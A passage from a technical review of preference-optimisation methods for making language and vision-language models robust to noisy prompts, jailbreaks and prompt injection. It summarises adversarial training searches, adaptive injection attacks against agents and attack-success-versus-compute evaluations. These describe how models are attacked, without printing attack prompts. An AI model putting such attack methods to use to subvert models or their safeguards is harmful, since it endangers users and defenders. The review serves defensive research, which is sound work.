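
| Method | Alpaca-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.7 (3.2) | 76.9 (1.4) |
| Contrastive learning only | 58.6 (4.1) | 81.5 (1.8) |
| Inverse DPO only | 62.7 (4.0) | 82.9 (0.6) |
| CoIPO | 63.9 (3.9) | 83.5 (0.5) |

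"Inverse DPO only" is the log-probability version of the loss. It achieves most of CoIPO's gain over fine-tuning, 8.0 of 9.2 points on Alpaca and 6.0 of 6.6 on Qwen. The full loss adds about another point, nearly all of it in clean accuracy, and barely changes the drop. The contrastive row is CoIN, with identical scores, so it does not show the effect of removing one part of CoIPO.

The study did not include training without the unrelated prompt, so we cannot tell whether the benefit comes from matching the noisy prompt to the clean one or from separating it from the unrelated one. The separation could raise accuracy even without noise. The correct answer to a sentiment prompt is "positive" or "negative", while the correct answer to an MRPC prompt is "equivalent" or "not_equivalent". Pushing the model's output distributions for the two prompts apart would teach it which labels belong to which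 task. Before training, Alpaca scored only 30% on clean QQP prompts, which also have two possible labels, so it may often have given neither. This explanation fits the large gains on clean prompts, but nobody has tested it.

It is also unclear whether the benchmark measures unstable judgements or unstable wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) measured how much a model's score varied between paraphrases of an instruction, before and after fine-tuning. On a product-search task, Qwen3-8B seemed to become more sensitive after fine-tuning when it wrote its answers freely, but the increase disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels instead. Average accuracy was similar under both methods, and more than 99.8% of the free answers were valid labels, so badly formatted answers do not explain the difference.

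### Mathematics, code and TruthfulQA

Yang and colleagues also checked whether CoIPO damages abilities that it does not train. The table gives scores before and after training for three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short programs) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with a misconception). For TruthfulQA, it shows only BLEU accuracy, one of four text-overlap measures.

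| Model | GSM8K | MBPP | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 7.2 → 6.3 | 18.0 → 17.8 | 34.1 → 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 74.4 | 35.6 → 32.8 | 46.8 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.7 → 84.8 | 36.4 → 43.2 | 53.4 → 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.0 → 86.3 | 74.2 → 77.0 | 50.2 → 50.2 |

The larger models improved at mathematics and code, but Qwen2.5-7B got worse at code. Across the four TruthfulQA measures and four models, ten scores fell, five rose and one stayed the same. These results rule out severe damage, but they do not show that inverse DPO improves reasoning. The comparison leaves out fine-tuning and CoIN, and practice at giving short answers in a fixed format might raise a mathematics score that requires an exact match. The prompts in these tests had no added noise.

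### Repairing the prompt instead

A developer could instead correct a noisy prompt before the model answers it. Yang and colleagues argue that this is inferior, and they compare CoIPO with two methods that rewrite prompts. One of them, BATprompt, averaged 73.4% under noise, compared with 83.3% for CoIPO. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5% on the noisy prompts without repair or fine-tuning. If BATprompt used the same model without fine-tuning, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from what CoIPO's model learned about the five tasks. A fairer test would repair the prompts and then give them to a fine-tuned model.

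The comparison with the other method, PromptAgent, contains an error. The table is for MRPC, where PromptAgent averaged 39.6%, but the table's figure for CoIPO, 83.5%, is the average over all five tasks. CoIPO averaged 77.6% on MRPC. PromptAgent still scores far below that, and below the untrained model's 58.1%, so it is a poor representative of prompt repair.

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, reached a different conclusion about preprocessing. They edited characters and words in task instructions for Llama 3 and Flan-T5 and compared several remedies. Self-denoising, in which a language model cleans up the instruction first, gave substantially larger gains on average than the alternatives, including supervised methods. Their study came before CoIPO and did not test it. Self-denoising requires extra computation for every prompt,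 whereas CoIPO adds none after training.

### Independent evidence

The machine learning conference ICLR published Yang and colleagues' peer-reviewed paper in 2026, and the code and data are public. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of CoIPO and no later study comparing it with other methods.

The closest independent evidence concerns two related methods. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, which covered types of task not used in training. For each task, they measured each model's average performance across wordings and its performance on the best and worst wording. CoIN had the highest average on Qwen3-8B, but fine-tuning on a mixture of wordings did about as well or better on the other three models. The gap between the best and worst wording was still 40% to 57% of performance under every method.

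They also tested PPCL, which adds a penalty to the supervised loss when the model's output distributions differ between two wordings of the same prompt. This penalty resembles the first half of CoIPO's loss. With Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence on held-out examples from the training tasks was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with plain fine-tuning on shuffled wordings. PPCL's advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks, where the divergence was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 with plain fine-tuning. CoIPO could fail in the same way on new tasks, and NoisyPromptBench would probably not detect the failure.

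CoIN's failure seems to have a different cause, which CoIPO may avoid. CoIN strongly changed the internal vectors at the end of the answer, where its loss applies, but had little effect on those at the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer's first token. CoIPO's loss acts directly on that prediction.

### An experiment to separate robustness from accuracy

To test whether inverse DPO reduces sensitivity, researchers would need to train several versions of one model on the same examples, adding one training component at a time.

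| Training | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Supervised loss on clean prompts | Knowledge of the tasks and labels |
| Supervised loss on clean and noisy prompts | Practice with noise |
| The same, plus a penalty for diverging from the original model's clean answers | Matching the noisy prompt to the clean one |
| The same supervised loss, plus the log-probability version of inverse DPO | A contrast with an unrelated prompt |
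| The same supervised loss, plus the full CoIPO loss | Matching and contrast together |

Each version needs at least three seeds and its own search for a learning rate and, where there is an extra term, for that term's weight. The test should include tasks and a kind of noise that are absent from training. With four kinds of noise, researchers could train on three and test on the fourth, repeating this until each kind has been held out once. A person should confirm that the task is still clear from the noisy prompts.

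Researchers should then save each model at many points during training and compare versions with equal clean accuracy. If CoIPO and fine-tuning both reach 80% on clean prompts, any difference in accuracy on noisy prompts has to come from sensitivity to the noise.

The average drop in accuracy can hide unstable answers. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right on clean prompts and 78 right on noisy ones. In the first model, noise turns 2 right answers wrong. In the second, it turns 12 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, so 22 questions are affected even though the drop is the same. The experiment should therefore count changes in both directions, both when the model answers freely and when it must choose one of the permitted labels.

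If inverse DPO makes a model more robust, a model trained with CoIPO should change fewer of its answers when noise is added to the prompts than an model fine-tuned on noisy prompts that is equally accurate on clean ones. This should also hold for the kind of noise left out of training. If both models change equally many answers, CoIPO's lead in the published tests is probably a gain in general accuracy. The noise in this experiment would be random, so robustness to adaptive attacks would need a separate test.

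## Sampled perturbations and worst-case perturbations

Tests with random noise, like CoIPO's, estimate average robustness. Estimating worst-case robustness requires a search for the most harmful perturbation.

### Two kinds of risk

Let $T(x)$ be a stated set of altered versions of the prompt $x$, and let $q$ be a distribution for sampling from that set. Let $\ell_\theta(\bar{x})$ be the model's loss on an altered version $\bar{x}$, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average risk and the worst-case risk are

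$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell_\theta(\bar{x})\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{wc}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\bar{x}\in T(x)}\ell_\theta(\bar{x})\Big]$$

Suppose $T(x)$ contains 100 rewordings of the train question, all equally likely, and the model gets exactly one wrong. Its average error on this question is 1% and its worst-case error is 100%. A tester who tries ten different rewordings at random will miss the failure 90% of the time.

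For a set this small, if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, an average error below 1% must be zero, so no version fails. But sets of perturbations grow quickly. If each of ten words can stay as it is or change to one of three synonyms, there are over a million versions, and one failing version barely affects the average.

DPO on sampled perturbed prompts minimises the average loss. One policy might have a margin of 5 on 99 rewordings of a prompt and −3 on the last, while another has a margin of 3 on all 100. The average DPO loss is 0.037 for the first policy and 0.049 for the second, so training favours the first, even though its loss on the worst rewording is 3.05, compared with 0.05 for the second.

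DPO's gradient weight helps a little by emphasising failures. The failing version has a weight of 0.95 and each of the others has 0.007, so the failure supplies 59% of the total weight. With one failure among a million versions, its share would be about 0.01%, and sampling would probably never find it. *A-IPO* (2025) points out that DPO has no inner maximisation over changes to the prompt.

### Putting a search inside the training loop

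Adversarial training adds that maximisation. Each training step starts with a search for a harmful perturbation, and the model then learns from the result. In preference training, the search usually looks for the version that makes the dispreferred answer most likely:

$$\bar{x}^*=\arg\max_{\bar{x}\in T(x)}\;\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\bar{x})$$

A preference step on $\bar{x}^*$ then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of $y_l$. The next search runs against the updated model, so unlike a fixed set of perturbed prompts, it can adapt and find a new weakness once training has fixed the old one.

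This search does not always find the prompt with the highest preference loss. Suppose 40 has probability 0.45 and 54 has probability 0.50 when the user suggests 54, and these fall to 0.02 and 0.30 when the question contains typos. The search picks the prompt with the suggestion because 54 is more likely there. But the odds of 40 against 54 are 0.9 to 1 with the suggestion and only 0.07 to 1 with the typos, so the typos give the higher loss if the reference model is evaluated on the clean prompt, as in several methods below.

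### Searching over embeddings and over text

Searching over text is slow because there are so many combinations of tokens. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, needs 2,565 forward passes to find one attack. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) instead searches over embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input. Unlike a token, an embedding can change by a small amount in any direction, so the search can follow a gradient. Ten steps were enough to find an attack, and a whole training run took about 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

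Their preference method, CAPO, is IPO with a perturbation δ, found by the search, added to the embeddings. The quantity that IPO pulls towards its target becomes

$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where δ can move each token's vector by at most a distance ε. The reference model receives the unperturbed prompt, as it later did in SecPO. Xhonneux and colleagues found that perturbing its input too made training with the DPO loss unstable.

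In the CAPO training data, the preferred answer to every harmful request was the same short refusal. After CAPO, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) resisted every attack in the test, but the test had only 40 requests, and zero successes in 40 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 7%. A control run on a small Gemma model gives clearer evidence that the search matters, because robustness did not improve when the loss and data were the same but the search was removed. A larger ε or a smaller β made the model more robust but less useful.

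A ball of embeddings around a prompt contains points that no text produces, and it excludes most rewordings, since an extra word adds a vector instead of moving one. Robustness inside the ball may therefore not carry over to text, so this has to be tested. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the losses under embedding attacks and text attacks, but their p-value (0.0075) implies that they computed it from only four models.

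They also found a failure outside the ball. Nearly all the training requests were commands, and the trained models tended to refuse commands and accept polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. The problem was worst in a model trained with R2D2. Standard benchmarks can hide it because they often leave out the chat formatting that triggers the refusals.

Later work has tried to close the gap between embedding attacks and text attacks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine both in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT's running time is close to CAPO's. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains theoretically why training on embedding attacks helps against text attacks, though its analysis covers linear transformers,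 which are much simpler than real language models.

For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues tried searching over embeddings while developing SecPO and did not find it effective. They search over text instead, using other language models. For every training example, an attacker model generates eight injections, a judge model scores how well each one works, and the attacker revises the best one. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the strongest injection goes into the preference pair. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs.

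DPO on fixed attacks reduced the success rate of fixed test attacks to 1.8%, but an adaptive attack with 800 attempts per example succeeded 89.1% of the time. Adding the search to DPO reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 29.2%, and then replacing the DPO loss with SecPO's reduced it to 12.3%. Most of the improvement on this model therefore came from the search.

For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the injections that the search had found against Llama, so the training set was fixed again, though with much stronger attacks. DPO reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 93.7% to 60.9%, while SecPO reduced it to 13.3%.

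### Adversary-Aware DPO

Images suit this kind of training because small changes to an image's pixel values still leave an image that an attacker could submit. In *Adversary-Aware DPO*, Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025) train vision-language models to refuse harmful requests. Their inner search changes the pixels, within a limit, to make a harmful answer as likely as possible.

The method first uses the search to attack images and trains a new reference model to answer safely on them, mixing in ordinary instruction data to keep the model useful. It then runs DPO with this reference model, repeating the search at every step. As in CAPO, the policy receives the attacked input while the reference model receives the clean one.

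The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attack columns show success rates in percent, so lower is better. MM-Vet and LLaVABench test the model on ordinary questions about images, and higher scores are better.

| Training | Image attack tailored to each request | One image attack for all requests | Text jailbreaks with images | MM-Vet | LLaVABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 64.5 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 59.5 |
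| Supervised fine-tuning | 76.0 | 19.0 | 27.1 | 28.6 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 33.0 | 12.0 | 9.6 | 28.9 | 54.4 |
| DPO with the new reference model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 23.3 | 47.7 |
| DPO with the search | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 51.6 |
| Both | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 | 48.2 |

The search inside DPO cut the success rate of tailored attacks from 33.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on ordinary questions. Adding the new reference model cut it to 1.0%, but that model's training is supervised, so much of the full method's robustness may not come from preference optimisation. The main comparison does not include results for the reference model on its own, which would have settled this.

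The full method lowered both ordinary scores by about 19% relative to the untrained model, though Weng and colleagues call the loss of usefulness slight. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, the LLaVABench score fell by 24%, from 66.8 to 50.9.

The search space also mattered. DPO with the search let through 8.5% of tailored image attacks when the researchers perturbed the pixels, but 31.5% when they perturbed the network's internal vectors.

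### AdPO and the price of robustness

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *AdPO*, want a model to describe an image correctly even after an attacker has altered it. Their search doesn't target a particular answer. It moves the image encoder's output as far as possible from its original output on the clean image. The model then describes both images. Its description of the clean image $v$ becomes the preferred answer, and its description of the attacked image $\tilde{v}$ becomes the dispreferred one. With $x$ as the text of the question, the margin is

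$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid v,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid\tilde{v},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid\tilde{v},x)}$$

The normalising constants do not cancel. More importantly, the margin does not contain the probability of the correct description given the attacked image, so a model could reduce this loss by replacing one wrong description with another. Liu and colleagues report that the loss adds little robustness by itself, and they include a supervised term, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid\tilde{v},x)$, which directly rewards the correct description.

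They train only the image encoder, attached to a small language model, and then transfer it to larger models. The table compares the trained encoder with CLIP, the original encoder, and with FARE, an earlier defence that matches the encoder's outputs on clean and attacked images. COCO scores measure how closely captions match human ones, and VQAv2 scores are accuracies in percent. All the attacks in the table use a radius of 4/255, whatever the radius in training, so they can change each colour value by up to 4 steps on a scale of 255.

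| Model and encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA, FARE trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA, AdPO trained at 2/255 | 114.3 | 40.7 | 71.9 | 23.1 |
| LLaVA, AdPO trained at 4/255 | 109.2 | 47.8 | 70.0 | 32.4 |
| OpenFlamingo, CLIP | 79.7 | 1.1 | 48.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, AdPO trained at 2/255 | 79.6 | 29.4 | 48.2 | 23.2 |
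| OpenFlamingo, AdPO trained at 4/255 | 77.1 | 25.9 | 47.5 | 21.9 |

LLaVA shows the usual trade-off. Training against larger perturbations lowers its score on clean captions by 5.1 points and raises its score on attacked ones by 7.1. On OpenFlamingo, the larger radius lowers every score, both clean and attacked. The effect of λ is unclear, because Liu and colleagues write in one place that a larger λ improves robustness and in another that it improves clean performance. The form of the loss supports the first claim, since the λ term involves only attacked images.

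The defended LLaVA still loses more than half its VQAv2 accuracy under attack. But when the attacker had to make it produce one of five specific sentences, all 100 attempts failed, while every attempt against the original encoder succeeded. Forcing a chosen sentence is much harder than causing an error of any kind, so how robust the model looks depends on the attacker's goal.

*Aligning Visual Contrastive Learning Models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to train CLIP to ignore misleading words written on a picture. It uses fixed altered images instead of searching for them, so its loss measures average risk. It also adds a penalty that preserves the model's predictions on clean images.

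### Worst-case distributions of prompts

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) protects against changes in the distribution of prompts. Its objective is the highest expected loss over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance measures how far the data would have to move to get from one distribution to the other, so a distribution within it can contain prompts that never occur in the training data. TPO also protects against changes in the mix of user groups and against wrong preference labels.

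For a prompt embedding $h$, the cost of a move δ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, and the average cost over the data may not exceed a radius ρ. The worst expected loss then equals

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\sup_{\delta}\Big(\ell_\theta(h+\delta)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2\Big)\Big]\Big\}$$

so the problem again comes down to a search around each prompt, with a price γ on distance.

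The limit applies to the average, so the adversary can move some prompts further than others. With 100 prompts and ρ = 0.005, it can move every prompt by 0.1, or move only one prompt by 1. If someone proved that the expected error stays below 2% for every distribution in this set, then at most one of the 100 prompts could have a failing point within a distance of 0.1. That would be a strong result, but it would not identify the prompt, and a user who sends that prompt could get a wrong answer every time, which a guarantee for each prompt would rule out.

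TPO's theorem does not establish even the distributional bound for a trained language model, because it assumes a log-linear policy with bounded features, enough variety in the data and a fixed γ. Under these assumptions, the parameters that minimise the objective on finite data approach those that would minimise it with unlimited data. The bound on the distance between them is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so halving the bound requires that group to be 16 times as large. The theorem does not limit how often the resulting policy gives wrong answers.

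For any fixed γ, the formula gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss if the search over δ is exact and unrestricted. In training, Jian and Yang restrict each δ to a ball and approximate the search with a few gradient steps. Either change can lower the computed value, so it is no longer a reliable upper bound.

In one test, words in the prompts were replaced with synonyms, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was scored on how often it ranked the preferred answer higher. TPO scored 85.5% on average and 82.6% on the worst of six clusters of similar examples, compared with 83.2% and 77.0% for DPO. An earlier method that treats prompts, answers and labels as one distribution came close to TPO, with 85.1% and 82.2%. The test did not search for the most harmful synonyms for each prompt, so the worst-cluster scores are not worst-case results for individual prompts.

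### Why these methods certify nothing

An inner search can prove that a model fails by finding a prompt that breaks it, but only an exhaustive search can prove that no such prompt exists. The highest loss found is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a search that stops too early makes the model look safer than it is. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that scalable versions of distributionally robust DPO solve their minimax problems only approximately.

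Even a perfect search would cover only the set of perturbations that the designer chose. The polite questions in Xhonneux and colleagues' study lay outside the ball of embeddings, so more searching inside it would not have found them.

Even an exact worst-case margin does not determine how often the model gives the preferred answer, because the margin measures only the relative probability of two answers. Suppose the reference model is evaluated on the clean train question, where its odds of 40 against 54 are 16 to 1, and someone proves that the margin is at least 0 on every perturbation in the set. Then 40 is at least 16 times as likely as 54 on every version. The model could still answer 40 only 8% of the time, 54 half a percent of the time, and something else, such as 45, the rest of the time.

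For a set as small as 100 rewordings, a developer can instead run the model on every one, always taking the most likely token, and check the answers. This establishes the worst case for those 100 texts without using a loss function.

### How hard the evaluator tries

Most real sets of perturbations are too large to test exhaustively, so a robustness score depends on how much effort went into the search. If a model fails on one of 100 rewordings and an attacker draws rewordings at random with replacement, the chance of at least one failure is 1% after one attempt, 10% after ten, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. The chance of failure on one attempt is the average risk, and with more attempts the chance of at least one failure approaches the worst-case risk. An attacker who learns from unsuccessful attempts can find the failure faster.

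*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore plots attack success rate against the computation each attack uses. It tests three kinds of attack: ready-made templates, prompts that another model rewrites after each failure, and a gradient search that needs access to the model's weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded within ten queries.

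| Model | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 50 | 42 | 31 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 67 | 75 | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 90 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86 | 98 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 83 | 75 | 67 |

Tulu 3 became easier to break after DPO under all three attacks. Its developers used general preference data, so the result shows that preference training can reduce robustness when the data contain few attacks, but not whether DPO with attacked prompts would do the same.

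Safety training made Qwen3-4B more robust to rewriting attacks but less robust to gradient search. The benefit against rewriting appeared only when the attacker used more computation. With little computation, the original model was harder to break. An evaluator who stopped the rewriting attack early would therefore have wrongly ranked the original model as more robust to a persistent attacker.

Attacks differ in how much computation they need as well as in how often they succeed. Against Tulu 3 after DPO, templates reached a 50% success rate with about 41 trillion operations per request, rewriting with 80 trillion and gradient search with 521 trillion. Increasing Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed for 50% success by 20 for gradient search, but by only 2.8 for templates. A defender who tested only gradient search would therefore greatly overestimate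 the benefit of a larger model.

Ten queries is a small budget, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to particular defences. Chen and colleagues allowed 800 attempts on each of 80 office tasks from AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-27B trained with Meta-SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 78.8%. With SecPO and the stored injections, the rates were 0.0% and 8.8%. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, but the higher figure averages only seven successes and excludes any attack that would have needed more than 800 attempts.
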